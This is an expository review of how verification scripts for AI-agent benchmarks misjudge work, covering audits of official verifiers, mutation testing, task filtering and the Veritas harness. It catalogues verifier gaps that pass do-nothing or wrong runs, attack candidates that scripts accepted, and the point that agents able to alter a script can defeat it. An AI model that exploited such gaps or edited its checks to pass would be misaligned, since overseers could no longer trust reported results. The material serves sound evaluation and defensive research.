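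Giving the agent that writes the script more information does not necessarily help. Veritas gives it a description of the evidence the script will receive, the library of rules, and principles that warn against excessive strictness. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the principles on τ²-bench, the agent wrote more conditions and rejected more correct candidates. Agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 that the same harness achieved with none of the three. Repeated runs of two other setups differed by 0.04 and 0.08, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

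Some apparent false failures may be correct, because Zhang and colleagues use official verdicts as labels. If an official verifier passes incorrect work, a generated script that rightly fails it is counted as too strict. Zhang and colleagues removed the cases of this kind that they found. Such errors are also unlikely to explain many of the rejected reference solutions, which the benchmark's creators wrote as correct answers.

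### Evidence from real coding agents

Most of the candidates in both studies are constructed, and real attempts may differ from one another in ways that nobody thought to construct, but the imbalance also appears with real attempts. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had produced for 619 programming tasks, and had models write tests for each task. These tests play the same role as a verification script. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. On the code tasks in VerifierBench, the same model's scripts rejected 95.6% of wrong candidates and accepted 54.5% of correct ones.

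Scripts do not inevitably reject correct work, however. Claude Opus 4.8's tests accepted 76.5% of the correct patches and rejected 74.1% of the wrong ones. The tasks are also harder than average, because Lu and colleagues left out tasks where models could consistently write a test that detected the original fault.

In one task, the Caddy web server failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test required the repaired server to report an error if the setting was empty, a requirement that wasn't in the issue. The test accepted only 49.1% of the correct patches. Checking it against the reference patch would not have caught this flaw, because that patch happened to pass.

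Tests can also require incidental details of the reference patch. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, turned records of developers' work with coding agents into programming tasks and had GPT-5.6 Sol write the tests. They examined 30 tasks whose first set of tests had needed revision. Those first tests rejected 68.0% of the correct patches by one model and 80.9% by another, with GPT-6 Astra judging which patches were correct. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose tasks whose tests needed revision. The tests rejected correct patches mainly because they required details specific to the reference patch. For example, a test might call an internal function by its name in the reference patch, and so fail a correct patch that uses another name.

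## Why scripts accept wrong or incomplete work

False passes are harder to notice than false failures. A developer who sees correct work fail has a reason to inspect the script, but a wrong run that passes looks like any other success. Official verifiers and model-written scripts make many of the same mistakes.

### Checks that cover too little

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of difficult computer work with a separate grading program for each task. One task requires the agent to transfer and reorganise transaction data. Its grading program compares five overall counts but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to. Zhang and colleagues found that it gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

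Different sets of records can produce the same totals. Suppose a script for the March orders required two cancelled orders and refunds totaling $300.50. It would pass an agent that cancelled orders 103 and 105 and refunded the full $300.50 against one of them.

Other evaluators in Agents' Last Exam fail to check part of the result. One grades a list of genes whose activity differs between groups of samples. It calculates precision, the share of listed genes that are correct, over the true genes only, so an agent can add wrong genes without lowering it. In an option-pricing task, the evaluator never checks the exercise boundary, the price at which it becomes worthwhile to use the option early.

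Model-written scripts have similar gaps. In one VerifierBench task, the agent has to change the location in a user's profile without changing the name or email. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a script that checked the location but did not properly check the other two fields, and Yin and colleagues report that it accepted 12 of 18 wrong candidates. Kimi K3's script checked all three fields and accepted only two wrong candidates, both of which contained the same repeated call. Both scripts accepted all six correct candidates, so the extra checks caused no false failures.

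A script can be both too strict and too lenient. The DNA script that failed agents for relying on a default setting was too lenient about extra calls, rejecting them only if they used an unexpected tool. It therefore passed a candidate that made all the required calls and then an extra one with the same tool, although the official verifier rejects that candidate.

### The right form with the wrong content

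Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench, includes one on locating damage in a square plate 40 cm on each side. Twelve sensors form a ring on the plate. Each sends an ultrasonic wave in turn while the other 11 record it, which gives 12 × 11 = 132 signals. Damage mainly changes the signals that pass close to it. The agent receives the signals from one healthy plate and has to write a function, `predict`, that takes a set of signals and returns the position of the damage. The environment starts with a placeholder `predict` that always returns the centre of the plate.

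GLM-5.2, working in the open-source harness OpenCode, wrote a script that ran `predict` on signals from the healthy plate. That plate has no damage, so the script could check only the form of the answer, such as whether it was a point on the plate. The placeholder meets that condition, so an agent that did nothing would pass. Scripts from two other harnesses also accepted the placeholder.

With the guidance in Veritas, the same model wrote a script that simulated damage. For each of three points, the script altered the signals that passed within 2 cm, and the function then had to locate the point to within 3 cm. All three points are about 5.7 cm from the centre, so the placeholder fails, while the reference solution passes. The script classified all six candidates correctly, but the only incorrect candidates were the placeholder and an empty file, so this result doesn't show whether the script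 would reject a method that locates simulated damage but misses real damage by more than the official limit of 2 cm.

A test that runs the agent's code can still miss errors if its inputs are poorly chosen. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the function relu(x), which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A test that uses only negative inputs would also pass a program that always returns 0. They estimate that gaps in test inputs cause KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, to overstate by 31 percentage points how often agents write correct code.

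Some evaluators never run the code they grade. In a survival-analysis task from Agents' Last Exam, the evaluator searches the text of the agent's analysis script for five patterns, and it passes a solution whose survival times are random numbers.

Checking only the form can also be a deliberate choice, as in the Veritas scripts for the protein task. Under Veritas's instructions, the model must use the weakest comparison that still separates correct work from wrong work, and must not invent criteria. A script author who cannot work out the answer can either guess it and risk failing correct work, or leave it unchecked and risk passing wrong work. The plate script avoided this problem because it placed the simulated damage itself and so had the correct location to check against.

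### Dialogue in place of state

In banking task 23 from τ²-bench, a customer named Yuki Nakamura asks whether her spending qualifies her for a rebate on her credit card's annual fee. The agent should confirm her identity, check her transactions and tell her that she qualifies. The database should also contain her application for a different card by the end. To make a wrong candidate, Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and removed the call that records the identity check, along with its result. They left the rest of the conversation unchanged, including her date of birth and address.

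GLM-5.2's script from plain OpenCode accepts either of two signs that the agent verified the customer. One is a new record in the database's verification history. The other is a conversation in which the customer's messages contain at least one item from a list of personal details and the agent's messages contain at least one term such as "verify" or "date of birth". The wrong candidate has no record but passes because of the conversation. The script from Veritas requires the record, so it fails the candidate, as the official verifier does.

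The conversation is the weaker of the two signs. It shows that the agent asked for details and the customer supplied some, but not that the agent compared those details with the bank's records or logged the result.

### Records from before the run

A script can count an old record as the agent's work. Wang and colleagues run the script on the untouched initial state, which can expose this error. That test doesn't help if the record comes from a previous run and nobody has reset the environment.

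GPT-6 Astra encountered the second problem while testing its own script for an AppWorld task in which the agent must send a movie recommendation. It ran the script on a correct recommendation, a wrong one and an empty candidate, in that order, and the script passed the first two. The model found that changes persisted between tests, so the correct recommendation was probably still there when the script checked the wrong one. After the model added a reset before each run, the script passed only the correct candidate. The checklist for developers by Zhu and colleagues includes clearing all data left by earlier tasks before a new one starts.

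### Checks that never ran

Some verifiers count work as successful if no failure is reported. Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of their 267 initial tasks because of faults in the official material, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those 37, the software that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, the test opens a page in a browser and passes if no alert appears, so it also passes if the browser fails to start or times out. The last of the 37 gave different verdicts on the same candidate.

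They also excluded three SWE-bench tasks because the grading software misread part of the test output and gave full marks to a report with no test results, so an agent that did nothing could pass. The other five exclusions came from a tool-calling benchmark whose answer keys conflicted with its own rules on default settings.

The same fault can occur in a single line of a verification script. In Python, `all` returns `True` for an empty list, because no item in the list is false. Suppose a script for the March orders collects the orders to cancel in `due` and then runs this check:

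```python
all(after["orders"][n]["status"] == "cancelled" for n in due)
```

If the script looks for the month "March" but the database stores it as 3, the script finds no orders, so `due` is empty and the check passes every candidate. The script should first confirm that `due` contains at least one order. If it doesn't, or if a test crashes or never runs, the candidate should receive no verdict.

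BenchJack, an audit of agent benchmarks published in May 2026, showed that even a script with none of these faults cannot be trusted if it runs where the agent can alter it.

### An audit of official verifiers

To find out how common false passes are in official verifiers, Zhang and colleagues ran constructed candidates through the verifiers of six benchmarks. They built the candidates in several ways:

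- **τ²-bench:** They started from the reference solution. Removing a step or slightly changing an argument produced a near-miss, and adding a harmless lookup produced a valid variant.
- **Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science:** They cut the reference script short or damaged one of its output files, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1 or deleting a record.
- **DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks:** They removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patch.
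- **Agents' Last Exam:** A language model read each evaluator's code, reported suspected faults and wrote candidates to expose them. A second model tried to refute each report.

A fault counted as confirmed only if running the official verifier on a candidate produced the wrong verdict. Unexpected verdicts were also reviewed by hand to decide whether the verifier or the candidate was at fault.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed fault | What the verifier did |
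|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 (39%) | on 33, failed a no-op but passed a near-miss; on 24, passed a no-op when comparing databases |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 (33%) | passed a wrong candidate or failed a correct one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 (34%) | gave full marks to a patch with one block missing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 (18%) | passed damaged or incomplete work |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 39 | 3 (8%) | passed damaged or incomplete work |

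The sixth benchmark, MCP-Atlas, uses an LLM judge, which sometimes changed its verdict on identical input.

On the 33 τ²-bench tasks where the verifier accepted near-misses, it caught an average of 53% of the near-misses. An agent that skipped a step or got an argument slightly wrong on these tasks would pass about half the time. On the other 24 tasks, all of them airline tasks, the reference solution never changes the database, so an agent that does nothing matches it. Such an agent gets full marks on 23 of these tasks, while the remaining one also requires certain information in the agent's messages.

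This weakness was already known from the original τ-bench. The do-nothing agent that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025 passed 38% of its airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. The benchmark's developers released version 1.0.0 in March 2026, with "task quality" in the release title. Zhang and colleagues' audit, which cites that release, still found the 23 tasks. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, have also been audited by outsiders and repaired.

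The number of affected tasks in Agents' Last Exam depends on how much evidence a fault needs. The first model reported 723 suspected faults, of which 158 survived the second model's attempts to refute them. Zhang and colleagues tested 70 of these by running a candidate. They confirmed 36 and refuted two, and one test failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in their setup. The confirmed faults affect 27 tasks, and including the surviving but unconfirmed reports would raise the total to 62.

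The DeepSWE figure may be too high because Zhang and colleagues count every patch with a missing block as incomplete, and a block can be missing without breaking anything the task asks for. DeepSWE's developers wrote its verifiers by hand to accept any working implementation, and Zhang and colleagues consider them the strongest they examined. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 shortened or damaged candidates, but their review found that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement, some because the cut had removed only printed output. A similar review on DeepSWE could reduce the 36.

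### How often generated scripts pass attacks

VerifierBench also tests generated scripts against 798 attack candidates. Across the 19 models that Yin and colleagues tested in Pi, the average share of attacks that the scripts accepted ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.6% for Qwen3.7 Plus. GPT-6 Astra's scripts accepted 7.4%.

The share varied widely by type of task. On tool-call tasks, it ranged from 1.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 31.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. On code tasks, it was 0.0% for 17 of the 19 models. A low share is not necessarily a good sign, because GPT-5.1's scripts for code tasks passed no attacks but also passed no correct patches.

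The scripts also passed attacks more often than ordinary errors. Counting every candidate equally, GPT-6 Astra's scripts passed 84 of the 798 attacks (10.5%) and 144 of the 2,629 ordinary errors (5.5%). The same was true for every other model except GPT-5.6 Sol. Yin and colleagues prepared the attacks in advance and did not tailor them to each script, so attacks aimed at a particular script's gaps might succeed more often.

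Scripts that accept more correct work may also accept more wrong work. In Pi, the scripts GPT-6 Astra wrote for tool-call tasks with high reasoning effort passed 63 more correct candidates than those it wrote with low effort. They also passed 128 wrong candidates that the low-effort scripts had rejected, and rejected only three wrong candidates that the low-effort scripts had passed.

### Do official and generated verifiers make opposite mistakes?

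Zhang and colleagues conclude that official verifiers mainly pass wrong work, while generated verifiers mainly reject correct work. The evidence about generated verifiers is strong, although eight of the 19 models on VerifierBench showed the opposite pattern on tool-call tasks. The evidence about official verifiers is weaker because much of the audit could find only one kind of error.

On DeepSWE, every altered patch was meant to be wrong, so the experiment could reveal false passes but not false failures. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the damaged candidates that the official tests accepted, but relied on the tests' verdicts for the 89 that the tests rejected. If some of those 89 still met the task's requirements, any false failures among them went unnoticed. The τ²-bench verifiers accepted every valid variant, but these variants differed from the reference solution only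 by harmless additions.

The audit also treated a rejected reference solution differently depending on whether official tests or a generated script rejected it. When the official tests failed the reference solution on 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, Zhang and colleagues attributed the failures to their setup and excluded the tasks. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means the audit could not count an official verifier as too strict for rejecting its own reference solution. If a generated script rejects the reference solution, the audit counts that as a false failure.

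Agents' Last Exam provides better evidence, because the model examining the evaluators looked for both kinds of error. Of the 158 reports that survived attempts to refute them, 91 concerned evaluators that were too lenient and 29 concerned ones that were too strict. One of the strict evaluators gives a score of 0 to standard commands for SLURM, a system that schedules jobs on computing clusters. Most of the 158 reports lack a confirming test, but the ratio of about three to one suggests that these evaluators are more often too lenient than too strict.

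The two sets of results also use different units. The audit counts tasks on which at least one candidate exposes a fault, while studies of generated scripts usually report the share of candidates misjudged. Terminal-Bench allows a rough comparison in the same unit. Among candidates made by shortening or damaging the reference solution, the official tests rejected 89 and passed 10 wrong ones. If all 89 rejections were right, the tests passed about 10% of the wrong candidates. The scripts from Veritas passed or could not judge about 11% of the 89 that the official tests rejected. The generated scripts were therefore no better at catching wrong work, and they also rejected many reference solutions.

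Differences in testing could explain much of the contrast. Benchmark developers normally run a verifier on the reference solution before release, which catches a script that rejects everything but not one that accepts too much. SWE-bench fits this explanation. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this review, and a year later other researchers found that 26 of them had tests that accepted wrong patches.

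Generated scripts show a similar shift towards leniency after filtering, as Zhou and colleagues found when they kept only tasks whose example solution passed. In the GPT-6 Astra batch, the scripts that remain after removing those that reject everything also lean slightly towards leniency, as official verifiers appear to.

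## How verification scripts are tested and improved

A developer can test a verification script by running it on candidates whose correct verdict is known. The set needs both correct and wrong candidates, or a script that always gives the same verdict could look perfect.

### Building a set of candidates

Most candidates are altered reference solutions. Yin and colleagues built 2,629 ordinary errors for VerifierBench, which fall into four groups: 222 in which the agent has not really begun, 999 that leave out part of the work, 907 that contain a wrong value or behaviour, and 501 that do something extra that breaks another requirement.

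A small set for the March orders could look like this:

| Candidate | What the agent did | Right verdict | Faulty script that it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | cancelled and refunded 101, then 104, and reported $300.50 | pass | looks for the status "void", which the shop never uses |
| Variant in form | the same, but reported $300.5 | pass | compares the total as text |
| Variant in route | cancelled and refunded 104 first | pass | requires order 101 to have the lower refund number |
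| Variant with a lookup | also looked up order 105 | pass | allows only the calls in the reference solution |
| No-op | changed nothing and reported $0 | fail | runs its only check on an empty list of orders |
| Partial work | cancelled and refunded only 101, and reported $140.00 | fail | checks only that some March order is cancelled |
| Near-miss | cancelled both, refunded only 101, and reported $300.50 | fail | checks the orders and the total but not the refunds |
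| Side effect | did everything correctly but also cancelled 105 | fail | checks only orders 101 and 104 |
| False claim | changed nothing and reported $300.50 | fail | checks only the total |

Yin and colleagues suggest finding more valid variants by tracing every condition in the script to the task's instruction, its tool definitions or the rules of its environment, and then varying what these leave unspecified. They did not test whether this produces better scripts.

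Candidates can also come from reading the script. When Zhang and colleagues audited official verifiers, they had a language model list the points in the code where the verdict changes. For each point, the model wrote a wrong candidate just beyond it and a correct one just inside it. They first tried the model on a sound verifier, where it reported nothing, and on one with a planted fault, which it found.

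Some faults show up only if the developer also changes the initial state. Suppose a script for the March orders selects orders of $100 or more instead of orders over $100. None of the five orders costs exactly $100, so the script gives the right verdict on every candidate in the table. The developer has to add an order for $100.00 to the database to expose the mistake.

#### Who should make the candidates

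If the agent that wrote the script also makes the candidates, they may share its misreading of the task. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness when ten agents checked their own solutions to a set of command-line tasks. The agents nearly always checked their complete solutions, but these checks detected only 61% of the wrong ones, and only 52% of the solutions with no detected error were correct. The study did not test scripts for grading other agents, but its results are a reason to use candidates from another source.

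A developer who adjusts a script until it handles one set of candidates needs to measure the result on new ones. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a verifier with adjustable thresholds that was tested on altered solutions not used to set them. Two people also judged 200 outputs without seeing the verifier's decisions or the intended labels. All six false failures in this test occurred because the candidate and the reference described the same surface but divided it into different meshes.

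Even the reference solution can be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive old software, reports 28 faults in its own verifiers, 24 of which caused correct work to fail. Running the reference implementation could show only that it and the verifier agreed on the cases tried. In one task, three models independently produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which had multiplied the figures by a factor that was not in the specification. When separate attempts agree with one another but not with the stored answer, the answer is worth rechecking.

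### Auditing the candidates and the verifier

A failed test shows that the label and the script disagree, but not which is wrong. Yin and colleagues therefore put their candidates and the official verifiers through six checks before using either. Zhang and colleagues use five tests, which they call gates. The two lists largely overlap:

| Check in VerifierBench | What it requires | Nearest gate in Veritas |
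|---|---|---|
| Replay | The verifier's verdict on every candidate matches the label | The verifier passes the reference solution (gate 1), and a person resolves every mismatch (gate 4) |
| Repeatability | A rerun from the same initial state gives the same verdict | Three runs agree (gate 5) |
| Provenance | Every recorded verdict can be traced to the exact candidate and version of the verifier | none |
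| Consistency of inputs and labels | No two candidates for a task have opposite labels if they give the verifier identical evidence | none |
| Trivial baselines | The candidates expose a verifier that always passes, one that always fails, and one that passes only the reference solution | The verifier passes some candidates and fails others (gate 2) |
| Mutation testing | Altering one check changes the verdict on some candidate | Deleting one check changes the verdict on some candidate (gate 3) |

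Replay finds most outright mistakes if someone investigates each mismatch. Under gate 4, a person must determine whether the candidate or the verifier caused the mismatch and may not drop it.

Provenance guards against a bookkeeping error in which a developer corrects a candidate but keeps the verdict on the uncorrected version.

The consistency check detects tasks that no script could grade from the inputs it receives. For example, if the agent has to ask the owner before it cancels anything, a script that receives only the final database and the closing message cannot check whether the agent asked. The developer then has to give the script the full trajectory or drop the requirement.

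The most useful trivial baseline to rule out is a verifier that passes only the reference solution. It does well on any set without valid variants, and gate 2 does not exclude it.

Of the 146 tasks from τ²-bench, 89 passed the gates, and many of the others had faults in the official verifier. On SWE-bench Verified, 138 of 140 tasks passed, and the other two received different verdicts on repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues ran only gates 1, 2 and 4 on Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science, so the labels there were checked less thoroughly. All 222 tasks in VerifierBench pass all six checks.

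A verifier passes when its verdicts match the labels on the candidates that somebody thought to build. It can still pass every check if the verifier and the labels are based on the same misreading of the task.

### Mutation testing

Programmers use mutation testing to judge a set of tests, planting small faults in a program and checking whether any test fails. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that tests that detect planted faults also tend to detect real ones, and that the share of the code the tests run is a weaker guide to whether they will. *GateTruth* (2026) applies the method to benchmarks for chip design. It confirms that the reference design passes a benchmark's tests, plants faults in the design, such as a reversed comparison, and measures how many the tests catch. A near-miss, which is a solution with a planted fault, tests a verification script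 in the same way.

Yin et al. and Zhang et al. also plant faults in the verifier itself. They delete or weaken one check, then run the altered verifier on the same candidates. If no verdict changes, the candidates cannot show whether that check works.

For example, the earlier March orders script that took its values from the reference solution has seven checks. They cover the reported total (check 1), the cancellations of orders 101 and 104 (checks 2 and 3), the new refunds (check 4) and the unchanged orders 102, 103 and 105 (checks 5 to 7).

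The full script gives the right verdict on all nine candidates in the table above. It wrongly passes the near-miss with the missing refund if check 4 is deleted, and the run that also cancelled 105 if check 7 is deleted. Deleting any one of the other five checks changes no verdict. The partial run, for example, fails checks 1, 3 and 4, so removing one of them still leaves two that reject it.

The set therefore tests only two of the seven checks, although it looked thorough. Five more near-misses cover the rest, each correct except for one error: a wrong total, order 101 left pending, order 104 left pending, order 102 changed, or order 103 changed. With these added, deleting any one of the seven checks changes at least one verdict.

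Sometimes no real run can fail one check without failing another. If the shop's software did not allow refunds on pending orders, an agent could not refund order 101 without cancelling it, so any run that failed check 2 would also fail check 4. Yin and colleagues handle this by removing the interfering check from both versions of the script. Here, they would delete check 4 and compare the script's verdicts with and without check 2. They give examples of such paired tests for 87 mutations on tool-call tasks, and count them separately because they show only that a check matters when another has been removed.

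The candidates exposed all 1,410 mutations. A crash did not count, since both versions of the script had to return a verdict. However, the mutations are spread unevenly across tasks. Tool-call tasks account for 955 of them, while the 80 state tasks have only 220, or two to three each. On τ²-bench, the three mutations per task alter the checks on the database, the agent's calls and its messages. The candidates expose a change to the database check as a whole, but they might not expose a comparison that ignored one table.

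Mutation testing also cannot find a missing check, because there is nothing to delete. It cannot show that an existing check belongs in the script either. Suppose a script requires separate refunds although the task allows a combined one. Deleting that rule changes the verdict on a correct combined refund from fail to pass, so the rule counts as tested. Replay reveals the problem because the original script fails a candidate labeled "pass".

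### Keeping only tasks that an agent can pass

When a system generates thousands of tasks, building and labelling candidates for each one takes a lot of work. A simpler test is to have an agent attempt each task several times and count how many attempts the script passes. *Agent-World* keeps a programmatic task if the generated script passes at least two of five attempts.

If each attempt passes independently with probability q, the chance of keeping the task is one minus the chance of no passes and the chance of exactly one:

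P(kept) = 1 − (1 − q)⁵ − 5q(1 − q)⁴

At q = 0.3, this is 1 − 0.168 − 0.360, or about 47%. But q is the chance that the script passes the attempt, which can differ from the chance that the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeds with probability s, and TPR and TNR are the script's rates on this agent's attempts at this task, then:

q = s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − TNR)

The table shows the results of both formulas for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time and for an impossible task (s = 0). Each script judges correctly except where noted.

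| Script | Kept if the agent succeeds 30% of the time | Kept if the task is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| always right | 47% | 0% |
| fails half of the correct work | 16% | 0% |
| fails everything | 0% | 0% |
| passes a fifth of the wrong work | 73% | 26% |
| passes everything | 100% | 100% |

The filter reliably removes scripts that fail everything, which caused most of the false failures on VerifierBench. But it also discards sound scripts when the task is too hard for the agent, because those scripts correctly fail every attempt. The filter favours lenient scripts as well. With the 30% agent, a script that passes a fifth of the wrong work is more likely to survive than a perfect one, and a script that passes everything always survives.

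Allowing more attempts without raising the threshold would make this worse. If the rule required two passes in ten attempts, the impossible task with the fairly lenient script would be kept 62% of the time, up from 26%.

*CodeMidas* (2026), which generates programming tasks, keeps a task only if a strong model's attempts include at least one pass and at least one fail. This rule removes scripts that pass everything and tasks that the model always completes. But a single wrong pass can be enough to keep an impossible task. If the model makes five attempts and the script passes a fifth of incorrect work, the chance of keeping an impossible task is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵, or 67%.

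Both rules count passes without checking whether they are correct. In a separate step, *CodeMidas* has a coding agent try each task four times. A second agent then reviews the attempts alongside the task statement, the verifier and the reference solution, and can flag individual verdicts that may be wrong. The earlier test on the untouched initial state also catches scripts that pass everything.

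### Guiding the model while it writes

Zhang and colleagues try to prevent mistakes in a script before it is ready to test. Their system, Veritas, makes three additions to the OpenCode harness. The model writes the script without access to any candidate or reference solution.

The instructions begin by listing the evidence the script will receive, such as the messages and the database before and after the run. Every check must rest on this evidence. If a requirement leaves no trace in it, the model must leave that requirement unchecked rather than invent a substitute. When the database can settle a question, it takes precedence over the messages. Zhang and colleagues added this last rule after seeing scripts pass candidates whose messages contradicted the database.

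**The library of domain rules** holds 19,603 entries, which the model searches like a set of files. The model uses only the rules that apply and notes the source of each one in the script. The library is active only when the script will receive the trajectory, so it affects only τ²-bench among the four benchmarks on which Zhang and colleagues grade agents' work. Nearly all the entries concern finance and law. Those relevant to τ²-bench are 77 airline rules and 698 banking entries, all drawn from the benchmark itself, though the airline rules come from tasks outside the evaluation.

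**Nine principles.** In shortened form, they tell the model to:

1. work out the expected result from the task alone
2. judge results that the task requires, not how the agent produced them
3. fail work that is missing, wrong, partial or faked
4. pass correct work that differs in wording, order or format
5. never write a script that always passes or always fails
6. not look up or copy official answers
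7. always deliver a script, and make it tolerate missing fields
8. use the weakest comparison that still separates correct work from wrong work
9. check at the end that the script loads and has the required function.

The principles are a substitute for testing. The seventh is an instruction not to test work repeatedly, whereas Yin and colleagues advise reserving part of the budget for tests. Veritas does try out each finished script, but on τ²-bench this step checks only that the file exists and loads.

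#### Measuring agreement

Zhang and colleagues compare each script's verdicts with the official ones using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of candidates on which the verdicts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the script passes a share p_V of the candidates and the official labels pass a share p_L, then:

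p_e = p_V × p_L + (1 − p_V)(1 − p_L)

The invented script from the first section judged 26 of 30 candidates correctly, so p_o is 0.867. It passed 8 of the 30, while 10 were correct, which gives p_e = 0.578 and κ = 0.68. A script that failed all 30 candidates would have a κ of 0.

A missing verdict counts as the opposite of the label, so crashing cannot raise a script's score. This penalty can decide how harnesses rank. On Terminal-Bench, scripts written in the Pi harness had the highest kappa, 0.671, on the candidates they judged. But they gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 candidates, and counting those as errors lowers their kappa to 0.048.

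#### What the additions achieved

With GLM-5.2 writing the scripts, Veritas had the highest agreement on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Veritas | OpenCode without the additions | Best of seven plain harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.787 | 0.563 | 0.726 (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.720 | 0.678 | 0.693 (Pi) |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.465 | 0.336 | 0.387 (Codex) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.548 | 0.474 | 0.474 (OpenCode) |

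The lead over the best plain harness is small. On τ²-bench, it is 0.061, less than the 0.083 difference between two runs of plain Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues also designed the additions using the same τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks that appear in the table. The two terminal benchmarks provide better evidence because neither influenced the design, although they have only 33 and 39 tasks. The 0.224 improvement over plain OpenCode on τ²-bench is much larger than the differences between repeated runs.

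Removing one addition at a time on τ²-bench gave these results:

| Version | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All three additions | 0.787 |
| Without the list of evidence | 0.726 |
| Without the library | 0.472 |
| Without the principles | 0.250 |
| None of the three | 0.563 |

The principles matter most, because they keep the scripts from becoming too strict. Removing only the library also left the result below that of plain OpenCode, so the additions seem to depend on one another. The library's effect is hard to generalize, because its banking and airline entries come from the benchmark being tested. A developer who has the shop's or airline's policy could give it to the model directly.

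On SWE-bench Verified, the list of evidence mainly helped the model produce a working script. Without the list, the number of candidates with no verdict rose from 15 to 46, while agreement on the rest barely changed.

The additions do not help every model or harness. Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with the harnesses that three other vendors provide for their own models. With Qwen3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas led on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex led on three, by 0.540 to 0.423 on Terminal-Bench-Science and by about 0.03 on the other two. The fourth, τ²-bench, had no usable results because the model delivered scripts for none of the 47 banking tasks in Veritas and for only two in Codex. These comparisons change the underlying harness as well as the instructions, so they do not isolate the effect of the three additions. Adding the same instructions to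 Claude Code running GLM-5.2 raised its agreement on Terminal-Bench from 0.238 to 0.586 but lowered it on τ²-bench from 0.726 to 0.688.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve Veritas automatically. In each of 32 rounds, a model or a researcher proposed one change, and they kept it only if agreement improved on a separate set of tasks. They kept four changes. Two of these became principles 8 and 9, but both came early, when the improvement did not have to be statistically significant. In the last seven rounds, the improvement had to be significant and hold up in a second run, and no change met that standard. One rejected change was to test each script on artificial wrong candidates. A likely reason for the rejection is that most errors were false failures, which only correct candidates can expose.

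### Repairing scripts after real runs

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, use real attempts to find faults. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, and its scripts rely on the shared inspectors described earlier. Before generating the final tasks, they repair the inspectors and scripts as follows:

1. A strong agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks in each application, and the system saves each trajectory and final state.
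2. An LLM judge examines the attempt and decides whether it met each requirement.
3. The script judges the same requirements from the same final state.
4. A comparison step finds the disagreements and decides whether the agent or the script was at fault.
5. If the script was at fault, a model repairs it and runs it again on the saved state, for up to three rounds in the reported test.

During a repair, the model may change the script, the inspectors or their documentation, but not the task, the expected outcome or the saved attempt. It therefore cannot reach agreement by making the task easier.

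One task in the photo application darktable was to import three images, create a tag, attach it to all three, and give each image a star rating. The judge found that the agent had met all ten requirements, but the script failed the four that involved the tag. The script looked for the tag table in `library.db`, while darktable kept it in `data.db`. The database returned an error, which the script treated as a fail. The repaired script combined data from both files and marked all ten requirements as met. Tests on made-up data had missed the fault because it came from a wrong assumption about how the real application stores its tags.

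Wei and colleagues tested the method on 450 simple tasks. The script and the judge disagreed on 159, and the script was at fault in 76 of these. The system repaired 68 of the 76 (89%), including 47 in the first round. A script counted as repaired once it agreed with the judge, which may itself be wrong, so a comparison with human verdicts on a separate set of 120 tasks is more informative. Agreement with those verdicts rose from 85.2% before the repairs to 94.1% afterwards.

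The method finds a fault only when the judge and the script disagree, so it misses a wrong run that both accept. The choice of tasks also affects which faults it finds. A strong agent will complete most easy tasks, so its attempts at them include many correct runs and few wrong ones. Those attempts are well suited to finding false failures but less useful for finding false passes.

Repairing a script can also make it pass runs that should fail. If a script for the March orders wrongly fails a combined refund, a model could repair it with the overly simple check on the refund total mentioned earlier. The script's verdict would then match the judge's on the saved run, and only a near-miss would reveal the new fault.

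## Combining scripts with a language model as judge

A verification script misses whatever its author did not think to check, and it often misjudges open-ended wording. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errands across simulated services such as Gmail and Slack, describes a script that rejected a message postponing a software deployment because the message contained the words "deploy tonight". *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which tests voice agents, reports code that misread spoken postal codes and confused the number of instalments with the length of a term.

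If a record is missing from the final state, a script that reads only that state cannot distinguish an agent that skipped the step from a tool that failed. A script that looks for a new row will also fail a correct run that changed nothing because what the user asked for was already in place.

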